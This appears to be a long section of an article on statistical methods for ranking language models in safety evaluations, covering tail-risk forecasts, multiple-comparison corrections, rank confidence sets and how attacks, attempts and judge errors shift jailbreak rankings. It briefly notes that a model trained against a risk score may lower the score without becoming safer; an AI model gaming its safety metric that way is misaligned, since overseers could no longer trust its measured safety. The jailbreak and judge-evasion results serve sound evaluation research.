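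The method forecast other quantities more accurately. Its forecasts of how often prompts would exceed a set probability were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than three for the log-normal method. Using 1,000 prompts, it forecast the probability of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key term, Jones and colleagues estimated each prompt's probability of producing such a reply from 100 or 500 sampled answers. The forecasts of whether the worst prompt would exceed 50% were correct three times out of four.

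Comparing two models requires confidence intervals, which these forecasts lacked. The slope of a least-squares line through ten ordered scores has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{2/10}$, or 45%. In the invented example, an error of that size lowers the forecast from 1.7% to 0.3% or raises it to 5.8%. Two models with identical tails could therefore get forecasts that differ tenfold by chance.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this sampling noise is one of three sources of forecast error. With ten scores, the noise tends to make forecasts too high, which may be why fewer than half of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. If the true tail curves away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If a rare, dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the sample, the forecast will be too low. In one of the paper's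 test environments, adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the population. A sample of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of missing them all, but a deployment of 891 prompts would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues generated the prompts for each topic with a single instruction, so their samples were probably much more uniform than real traffic. The results on real prompts seem more relevant to most safety evaluations.

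A generalized Pareto fit can correct for some curvature, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it doesn't help when a rare kind of prompt is missing. They propose training the model itself so that its tail follows the line. This reduced squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main test environments. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

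### Ten thousand answers to one request

A single request can also have a tail, because a model that nearly always refuses it may occasionally comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, five open models responded to 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each, with no attempt to bypass their safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

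| Model | One answer, always the likeliest next word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few randomly sampled answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 answers per request, the order reversed. The gap at 10,000 answers per request is about 2.7 standard errors even without pairing, so it is probably real for requests like these.

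The early ranking may still be right despite the reversal. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 answers counts a request that fails half the time the same as one that fails once in 3,000. This measure suits a model that faces persistent attackers or a very large number of users. To estimate the expected number of harmful answers, an evaluator should instead average the failure probabilities, which could produce yet another ranking.

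Judge errors also add up over so many answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have received at least one harmful answer. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, which false alarms alone would produce at a rate of about one in 50,000. This suggests that the judge wrongly flagged far fewer than one in 10,000 safe answers, at least on Olmo's refusals, but it could make more mistakes with another model's style of answer.

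The paper uses importance sampling, which matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The evaluator samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are more common, and weights each one by how likely it is under the original model relative to the altered version. An answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered version counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

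The direct estimates used for this check are imprecise. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The check also left out requests with no harmful answers in 10,000, so it doesn't show whether the paper's smallest estimates, some below one in a billion, are accurate.

Rewording a request changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. Another model wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests, and the researchers estimated a failure probability for all 7,725. They then used a random 30% of the versions to forecast the worst of the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$, the probability that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

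$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The forecasts were close to the results, but the test was easier than it sounds. The paper describes splitting the versions at random, without grouping them by request. The chance that all 25 versions of one request land on the same side of the split is about 1 in 7,500, so almost certainly every request had versions on both sides. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. Testing forecasts for new requests would require keeping all versions of each request on the same side.

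The method also can't extrapolate far, because it takes $F$ directly from the sample. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds $\tau$, it forecasts a zero chance that any of the 5,400 new ones will. But even if the prompts are independent, seeing no failures in 2,300 is compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate of 0.13%, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 5,400 is 99.9%.

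Sequential rare-event simulation estimates probabilities further into the tail by searching in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the prompts, generates similar ones that are at least as extreme, and raises the threshold. The final probability is the product of the shares kept at each stage. The paper applied this method to excessively long and repetitive output, not to harmful content. It estimated from 3,700 queries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce more than 20,000 tokens on about one prompt in 3,000.

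That estimate applies to an artificial population of prompts built from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Repeated runs agreed with direct sampling in four test cases, but all of them involved failures common enough to sample directly, so the accuracy for rarer failures is unknown.

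## From pairwise comparisons to a ranking of many models

Almost every test described so far compares two models. A ranking of $M$ models involves $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 21 for 7 models, 55 for the 11 in SHARP and 190 for the 20 in Gray Swan's cheating test. If 20 models are equally safe and an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of 9.5 pairs will look significantly different. If the models' average scores are normally distributed with equal standard errors, the chance of at least one false positive is about 92%.

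### Correcting for many tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Bonferroni's method keeps it at or below $\alpha$ by comparing each of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$. This works even when the tests are dependent, because the $m$ chances of error add up to at most $\alpha$.

With 190 pairs, the significance threshold is 0.00026, so a difference has to exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping the power at 80% takes about 2.6 times as many prompts. For example, telling a 4% failure rate from a 12% one would need about 450 prompts per model instead of 177. With McNemar's exact test, a pair of models needs at least 13 discordant prompts to reach significance, even if all of them go in the same direction, compared with six for a single comparison.

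Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-k+1}$$

The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts only the differences before it. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the evaluator first reaches one of them, at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ has a p-value that low is at most $\alpha$.

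The table applies three methods to five p-values, for instance from comparing a new model with five older ones.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni's method finds one significant difference and Holm's finds three. Holm's method stops at the fourth p-value, 0.032, because it is above its threshold of 0.025. The last p-value is below its own threshold, but the difference doesn't count as significant because the method has already stopped.

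The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds all five because it controls a less strict error rate, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. The evaluator finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, then reports the $k$ differences with the smallest p-values. The original proof assumes independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons between all pairs of models don't strictly meet either condition. A version that works under any dependence divides the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 5.8 for 190 pairs.

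Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, such as choosing which of 190 differences to investigate with more prompts. For a published ranking, controlling the family-wise error rate is usually better, because readers will quote individual comparisons and a single false one can put a model in the wrong place. False discoveries are also most likely between models with similar scores, where readers most need to know whether the order is real.

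Bonferroni's and Holm's methods ignore the correlation between tests. Pairs that share a model have correlated results, and so do similar models that answer the same prompts. The step-down method of Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, makes use of this correlation:

1. Divide each pair's average difference by its standard error.
2. Resample whole prompts, subtract the original average differences from the new ones, divide by the standard errors and record the largest absolute value over all pairs.
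3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times, and accept every pair whose original value exceeds the 95th percentile of these maxima.
4. Remove the accepted pairs and repeat with the rest until no new pair passes.

Clarke, who wrote a Stata version, describes the method as considerably more powerful than Bonferroni's and Holm's. But the gain is small for 20 equally correlated models. The first critical value is 3.54 standard errors, compared with Bonferroni's 3.65, so the method needs about 5% fewer prompts. If the 20 models were ten pairs of nearly identical checkpoints, the critical value would fall to about 3.2. The method also relies on bootstrap estimates far out in the tail, which are unreliable when failures are rare. With a few dozen prompts, Holm's correction of exact p-values is safer.

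### Twenty models and ten domains

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models on 25 prompts in each of ten domains, such as misinformation and self-harm. The study dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the judge had scored them inconsistently. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. An analysis of variance, which tests whether all the averages are equal, gave p = 0.04. Yet Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing every pair, found no significant difference between any two models.

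Both tests used ten scores per model, one for each domain, and compared the gaps between models with the scatter among each model's scores. Most of that scatter came from differences between domains. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Because every model faced the same domains, these differences have no bearing on which model is safer, and a paired analysis would remove them.

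The published statistics are enough to estimate the effect of pairing. They imply that models account for 15% of the variation in the 200 scores, domains for 64% and everything else for 21%. The ratio $F$ compares the variation between models with the remaining variation, each divided by its degrees of freedom. Removing the variation between domains raises it from 1.68 to

$$F = \frac{0.151/19}{0.210/171} \approx 6.4$$

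which gives a p-value far below 0.001. The smallest gap that Tukey's test would call significant falls from about 40 points to about 21, and roughly 30 of the 190 pairs have a larger gap than that.

This analysis treats the ten domains as a sample of possible domains. For a claim about new prompts in these ten domains, the sample is the 226 prompts, and the gap between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Command R is at least six standard errors regardless of how their failures overlap. That gap easily remains significant after correcting for 190 pairs. Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to only ten evaluations per model, but much of the reason was ignoring the pairing. The top six models are within about 3 points of one another, and neither analysis would separate them with these data.

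Contreras's company, Aymara AI, sells the tool that generated the prompts and scored the responses. A human rater agreed with 93% of the scores in a sample of 226 responses, but the company hasn't published the full set of prompts, so outsiders can't check them.

### Seven models and 21 pairs

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) has the opposite problem. The study tested seven small open models on the same 250 adversarial prompts, 50 for each of five attack types. Attack success rates ranged from 17.2% for Llama-3-8B to 62.0% for Mistral-7B. In Mann-Whitney tests on the individual outcomes, 14 of the 21 pairs differed significantly, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

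On pass/fail scores, the Mann-Whitney test amounts to comparing two failure rates from separate samples. Repeating the comparisons from the published rates also gives 14 significant pairs. Nine of them remain significant after Holm's correction and 13 after Benjamini-Hochberg. Mistral-7B is clearly worse than each of the other six models, and those six pairs are significant with or without correction.

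But the unpaired test also discards information, for the same reason as in Contreras's analysis. Pooled over the models, direct requests succeeded 7.7% of the time and obfuscated ones, such as requests in code, 62.3%. Comparing models within each attack type removes this variation and makes the standard errors roughly 20% to 30% smaller, even if the models' failures are otherwise unrelated. Holm's method then finds significant differences between 13 pairs of models. Omitting the correction raised the original count of significant pairs, while omitting the pairing lowered it. These effects nearly cancelled out here, but they may not in another study.

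The count also gives little information about the top of the ranking. Llama-3-8B has the lowest rate, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from Llama-3.1-8B (18.4%) or Phi-4-14B (20.0%).

### The apparent best model

Choosing the model with the lowest observed failure rate exaggerates how safe it is. Suppose 20 models all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each answers its own 50 independent prompts. On average, the lowest observed rate will be 3.0% and the highest 18.5%, an apparent sixfold difference between equally safe models. The normal approximation puts the lowest rate at 2.1% because it ignores the skew of small counts.

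Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for choosing the model with the best score. A model with no failures in 50 prompts has a Wilson interval from 0% to 7.1%, which excludes a true failure rate of 10%. If every model's true rate is 10%, this happens 0.5% of the time for a model named in advance, but 9.8% of the time for the best of 20.

The bias is smaller when the models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, because their rates then rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.5 between their rates reduces the bias by about 30%. The bias also arises when all the models come from one company, so a developer who tests 20 checkpoints and releases the one that scores best will overestimate its safety.

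The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model again on new prompts and report only the new result, which would average 10% in this example. Some intervals also correct for the selection mathematically. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) describes one by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues, based on the distribution of a normal score given that it was the highest.

### Errors of sign and magnitude

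Reporting only significant differences causes a similar exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a significant result can mislead. A type S error is a significant difference with the wrong sign, which in a ranking puts two models in the wrong order. A type M error is a significant difference whose size is exaggerated. They measure this by dividing the average size of the significant estimates by the true difference.

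If two models have true failure rates of 4% and 12% and each is tested on 50 separate prompts, about 32% of studies find a significant difference. By the normal approximation, the gap reported in those studies averages 1.75 times the true gap, though almost none get the order wrong. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, only 6% of studies find a significant difference. The gap they report averages about seven times the true gap, and 18% of them rank the less safe model first.

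Correcting for multiple comparisons makes wrong orders much rarer but exaggerates the significant differences more, because only the largest estimates pass the stricter threshold. With Bonferroni's threshold for 190 pairs, the exaggeration factor for two models with rates of 4% and 12% rises from 1.75 to 2.7. Evaluators should therefore report intervals for all differences, including those that aren't significant.

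These calculations require the evaluator to assume a value for the true difference, which is unknown. The 2014 paper recommended the method both before and after collecting data, but Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman later said he would not use it in practice and valued it mainly as rhetoric. It still seems useful for planning if the evaluator tries several plausible differences.

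### Rank confidence sets

Model $j$'s true rank is one plus the number of models with an expected harm score lower than its own, $\mu_j$. A rank confidence set is the range of ranks that the data don't rule out for a model at a stated confidence level. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) derives these sets from pairwise differences, and *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for them.

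Suppose four models answer the same prompts and have average harm scores of 4, 9, 12 and 19, and the standard error of every difference is 2.3 points. The evaluator first calculates an interval for each of the six differences:

$$\bar x_j - \bar x_k \pm c \times SE_{jk}$$

The multiplier $c$ has to make all six intervals correct at once in 95% of studies. To find it, the software simulates normal scores with the estimated variances and correlations, then takes the 95th percentile of the largest standardized error among the six differences. Here $c$ is 2.57, so the evaluator counts one model as clearly better than another if their averages differ by more than $2.57 \times 2.3 = 5.9$ points.

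When four models are ranked, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, and its worst is four minus the number of clearly worse ones.

| Model | Average harm score | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | None | C, D | 1 to 2 |
| B | 9 | None | D | 1 to 3 |
| C | 12 | A | D | 2 to 3 |
| D | 19 | A, B, C | None | 4 |

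A step-down version repeats the calculation for the two unresolved pairs, A with B and B with C. The required difference falls to 5.1 points, which is still just above the 5-point difference between A and B, so the table doesn't change.

These sets are simultaneous, which means that in 95% of studies all four contain the true rank. An evaluator who decided in advance to ask only about A needs a marginal set, which involves only A's three comparisons. Once C and D are found to be clearly worse than A, only the comparison with B remains, and the required difference is $1.96 \times 2.3 = 4.5$ points. A's lead over B exceeds this, so A's marginal set contains only rank 1. This marginal set would not be valid if the evaluator had picked A because it came first.

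### Comparisons with the best

If the only question is which model is best, Jason Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best need fewer comparisons than a full ranking. For each model $i$, the method gives an interval for the difference between its expected score and that of the best other model, $\mu_i - \min_{j \ne i}\mu_j$. With $D_i = \bar x_i - \min_{j \ne i}\bar x_j$ and a margin $w$, the interval is

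$$\big[\min(0,\ D_i - w),\ \max(0,\ D_i + w)\big]$$

An interval that ends at zero means that no other model is better than this one, and an interval that starts at zero means that at least one other model is at least as good.

In the example, $w$ is the one-sided critical value, 2.06, times 2.3, or 4.7 points. $D_A$ is $4 - 9 = -5$, so A's interval runs from −9.7 to 0. $D_B$ is 5, so B's runs from 0 to 9.7. A is therefore the best of the four. This conclusion is stronger than the simultaneous rank sets allowed, and it is valid even though A was identified from the same data. The upper ends also help reject models, since model D could be as much as 19.7 points worse than the best.

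### Why resampled ranks can mislead

Many evaluators use a simpler method. They bootstrap the prompts, rank the models in every resample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Chandra and Xie explain that the usual theory behind the bootstrap doesn't apply to ranks, because a tiny change in a score can make a rank jump. If two models are truly tied, one will lead in the sample by chance, and most resamples will repeat that lead.

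In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that in simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from Holm-corrected paired t-tests. They used a demanding standard, counting an interval as correct only if it contained every position the tied models share. Without ties, the bootstrap's coverage was also 98%. But evaluators most need the intervals when models are nearly tied, and they don't know whether theirs are.

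*TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of AI agents from records of real use, ranked nine models by resampling its 107 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, four models had ranks from 2 to 5, and the other four had ranks from 6 to 9. The paper also gives intervals for the gaps between these groups, which are better evidence for the grouping than the resampled ranks. The gap after first place is 4.2 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.6, and remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs. The gap after fifth place is 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4 and a p-value of about 0.008, and is not significant after the correction. The evidence for a clear leader is therefore stronger than the evidence for a divide between fifth and sixth place.

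For pass/fail scores, rank sets based on McNemar's exact test and Holm's correction are valid for any number of independent prompts. Chandra and Xie offer a more general method with guaranteed coverage in small samples. They simulate the random noise many times, find which true scores would have produced the observed data with each simulated noise, and collect the resulting rankings. They leave out rankings that reverse too many pairs in the observed order.

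The guarantee depends on knowing how to simulate the noise. That assumption is reasonable for pass/fail results but much less so for graded harm scores, because their rare extreme values may be missing from the sample.

### Rank intervals across tasks and prompts

The choice of unit affects a ranking as much as it affects a single comparison. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results as independent, nearly every model had a single possible rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The average differences between models were the same in both analyses, and only the standard errors changed.

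Using the 100 wordings as the sample gave almost as clear a ranking as using all the results, so differences between subjects mattered more than wording, at least on this test.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* predicts a model's rank on a new task. The method calculates a rank interval for the model on each observed task, then takes a low quantile of the lower ends and a high quantile of the upper ends to form the predicted interval. If the tasks are a random sample, this interval contains the model's rank on the next task with a guaranteed probability. On MMLU, the 15 models were indistinguishable in abstract algebra but formed clear groups in macroeconomics.

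The guarantee in their main results is only 45%, because they chose intervals that cover roughly the middle half of tasks. A 95% guarantee would need more than 39 tasks. With ten tasks, like the ten domains in Contreras's study, the interval is informative only if the guarantee is below 82%.

Rankings based on human votes are similarly uncertain. For each vote, a person sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Neuhof and Benjamini applied Holm's correction to comparisons among 45 models from the voting site Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but OpenAI's o3, in second place, could have ranked anywhere from 2 to 7, and the model in 15th place anywhere from 10 to 20. These ranges matched Arena's own for about half the models and were wider for most of the others.

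*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used the same kind of votes to rank ten models separately for different types of prompts. For prompts tagged only as requiring specificity, Grok-4 ranked first and was the only model with a single possible rank. For a mixture of tags typical of complex coding, it was clearly last. Most other sets of possible ranks were wide. For example, Mistral's ran from 1 to 9 for problem-solving prompts.

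Two features of the analysis probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tables contain 100 marginal sets, one for each of ten models in each of ten categories, so about five could miss the true rank even if each has exactly 95% coverage. Picking out the most striking set is another case of selecting the best. The analysis also splits multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treats them as independent, although the votes in one conversation form a cluster.

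### Rankings that people watch as they grow

All these sets assume that the evaluator fixes the number of prompts in advance and looks at the results once. But people often check a ranking as results arrive and stop when it seems clear. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the rank sets 200 times. The sets used Holm's correction and should have been wrong in at most 5% of runs. They were wrong at some point in 30% of runs with McNemar's exact test and in 51% with a paired z-test.

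Their alternative, which was wrong in 1.6% of runs, extends the betting intervals for a single mean. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each question, bets that the first model will outscore the second. For each possible ordering of the models, the evaluator averages the money held by the gamblers who should not profit if that ordering is true. At a 5% error level, the evaluator permanently rules out an ordering when its average reaches 20. With at least 95% probability, the evaluator never rules out the true ordering, however often they check the results.

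Three models can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, and eight in 545,835, so ranking many models requires a shortcut. Khosravi and Huo applied one to the 20 highest-scoring models on six public benchmarks. Halfway through, it had separated 50% of the pairs on MMLU, 2% on the common-sense test WinoGrande and none on the science test ARC-Challenge. By the end, it had separated 82% to 99% of the pairs.

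The high final figures apply only to the questions in the benchmark. Certainty is bound to increase toward the end, because seeing every answer reveals the exact ranking on that fixed list. A claim about a wider population of prompts needs the other version of the method, which treats the prompts as a random sample from that population.

That version demands a lot of data for a small safety evaluation. With 20 models and the simplest correction for multiple pairs, a gambler's money has to reach 7,600. With the paper's default bets, reaching that amount takes at least 26 discordant prompts, all favoring the same model, twice as many as McNemar's exact test needs with Bonferroni's correction. An evaluator who can fix the number of prompts in advance and look at the results only once should do so, but someone who plans to add prompts until the ranking looks clear needs a method like this one.

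### Tiers or a full order

Many evaluators now group models into tiers instead of giving each model its own rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports how many models are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Tiers are less misleading than a numbered list when the data can't separate most neighbouring models, but they can still mislead.

Two models can each be statistically indistinguishable from a third and still differ significantly from each other. In the recalculation of Niloy and Rahaman's results by attack type, Gemma2-9B was not significantly different from Qwen2.5-7B or Phi-4-14B, but those two were significantly different from each other. Any division into tiers must therefore either separate Gemma from a model it doesn't significantly differ from, or put Qwen and Phi in the same tier even though they do.

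Khosravi and Huo define tiers by chains of clear differences. A model is in tier 3 if the longest such chain above it contains two models. In the four-model example, A and B are in tier 1, C is in tier 2 because A is clearly better than C, and D is in tier 3 because A is clearly better than C and C is clearly better than D. Khosravi and Huo prove that a model's true rank is at least as bad as its tier number. But B and C are in different tiers even though the data don't separate them. A model can also stay in tier 1 because there is too little data about it.

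Tiers also depend on the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, nearly every model may be in the top tier, which readers can mistake for evidence that they are equally safe. With half a million results, almost every model gets its own place, even when the differences are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing an indifference margin, such as 2 percentage points, and separating two models only if the data show a larger difference. An evaluator should set that margin in advance, based on what difference in harm would be meaningful.

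A full ranking is still useful to someone who has to choose one model and has no other reason to prefer any of them. The model with the lowest average harm score is the natural choice, even if its lead isn't significant. A public claim that one model is safer than another requires a significant difference, and significance also matters when the apparently safer model costs more. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest that buyers should choose by price or speed when rank sets are too wide to be informative. For safety, that makes sense only if the intervals for the differences between models rule out a gap large enough to matter.

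Reporting rank sets with a table of pairwise intervals avoids most of these problems, because it shows which orderings the data support without separating the other models. Rank sets become less informative as the list gets longer. Mogstad and colleagues found small rank sets when they compared the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility, but much less informative ones when they included all the zones. An evaluator with a few hundred prompts will usually learn more by choosing three or four models in advance and comparing them than by ranking twenty.

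## Whether a ranking holds for other prompts, attacks and judges

When an evaluator reports that one model is safer than another with p = 0.001, the p-value accounts for chance in which prompts they drew from an assumed population. The ranking can still reverse with a different mix of prompts, another attack, more attempts per prompt or another judge, and running more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce that risk.

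### The mix of prompts

Benchmark prompts are rarely a random sample of real requests. Researchers usually write or collect them in whatever numbers are convenient. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 harmful requests, has 100 about copyright and 25 about harassment, but there is no reason to think real misuse occurs in that ratio.

If category $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of requests and a model's expected harm score in that category is $\mu_c$, the model's overall expected harm score is $\sum_c w_c\mu_c$. Two models can therefore swap ranks when only the shares $w_c$ change, as in this invented example.

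| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on fraud requests | 2% | 8% |
| Failure rate on weapons requests | 30% | 10% |
| Overall, half of each | 16% | 9% |
| Overall, 90% fraud and 10% weapons | 4.8% | 8.2% |

If each model answers its own 400 prompts of each type, B is significantly safer with equal weights (p < 0.0001), but A is significantly safer when the same responses are weighted 90/10 (p = 0.015). The order changes when weapons requests make up 23% of the total. Severity works like a weight, so if a weapons failure were three times as bad as a fraud failure, B would have the lower expected harm even in the 90/10 mix. If one model is better in every category, no reweighting of these categories can reverse the ranking, which is a good reason to publish results by category.

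Some benchmarks include prompts from outside the population they claim to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for seven. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on two GPT models. On such a test, a model that refuses harmless questions looks safer than one that answers them.

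### The number of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates support a claim about relative safety only if the estimands are comparable and the rates are valid measurements of them. They illustrate the first condition with a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher score came from selecting among 392 responses per prompt, while the lower score used only one. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 would be $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

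They then repeated part of that study with two Llama 2 models and 100 prompts. They sampled 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The share of responses judged harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful response among its 49 rose as the settings became more random.

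The two rates differ because the second depends on how failures are spread over prompts. With 49 attempts per prompt, a model that always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest will fail at least once on 20% of them, while a model that fails 20% of the time on every prompt will fail at least once on nearly all of them. Settings that made responses more random moved the models toward this more even spread, lowering the failure probability of many prompts but raising that of others slightly above zero. Two models with the same failure rate per response can therefore rank very differently after many attempts, similar to how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B switched ranks after about 1,000 answers per request.

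In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B reversed when the evaluation rules changed. On 50 requests, the first attack succeeded 32% of the time with one response per request, and the second succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded 66% of the time and the second 16%. The paper reports no significance test, but both differences are significant by McNemar's exact test, whichever requests each attack succeeded on (p is at most about 0.03). The new rules also changed how the second attack searched, so the number of responses may not be the only cause of the reversal.

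### The choice of attack and its settings

Most attacks have settings that the evaluator must choose, and papers often report results for only the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench prompts, with 9 settings for the first and 36 for the second.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, average over settings | 39.7% | 51.6% |
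| First attack, best setting | 69% | 75% |
| Second attack, average over settings | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Second attack, best setting | 81% | 52% |

On Mistral-7B, the second attack's best setting was about five times as successful as its average setting. Luck can explain part of such a gap, just as it makes the best of 20 equally safe models look safer than it is.

The order of the two models also depends on the attack, so an evaluator who ran only one could have reported either model as more robust. Qwen3-0.6B was more vulnerable to the first attack in all nine settings, while Mistral-7B was more vulnerable to the second.

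Success rates also vary widely between attacks in newer models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and used a single judge to score the results. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average rate of 9.1%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time.

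### How judge errors change a difference

Suppose a model's true failure rate is $p$. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

$$r = sp + f(1-p)$$

If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, the difference between them becomes

$$r_A - r_B = (s-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

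A judge with $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 10% shrinks a true gap of 8 points to 6.4. This makes the gap harder to detect but can't reverse it as long as $s$ is larger than $f$.

A judge can reverse the ranking of two models if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A truly fails on 4% of prompts and model B on 12%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. If it wrongly flags 12% of A's safe responses but only 1% of B's, A's measured failure rate is 15.1% and B's is 11.7%. A would rank behind B if the judge wrongly flagged anything above 8.4% of A's safe responses. A larger sample makes this mistake look more certain. With 200 separate prompts per model, B's false lead would probably not be significant (p = 0.31 for these rates), but with 2,000 the p-value would be about 0.001.

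A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look less safe when both fail equally often. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful responses from the first model and wrongly flags more safe ones from the second.

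Good evidence shows that judge errors vary in this way. *Know Thy Judge* by Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) reports that changing the style of responses raised a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points, and that adversarial changes made some judges pass every harmful response as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six judge models on about 350 prompts and concluded that they are better at recognizing violent content than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

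In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. In one comparison of attacks, correcting for false positives moved the attack with the highest success rate to last place. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

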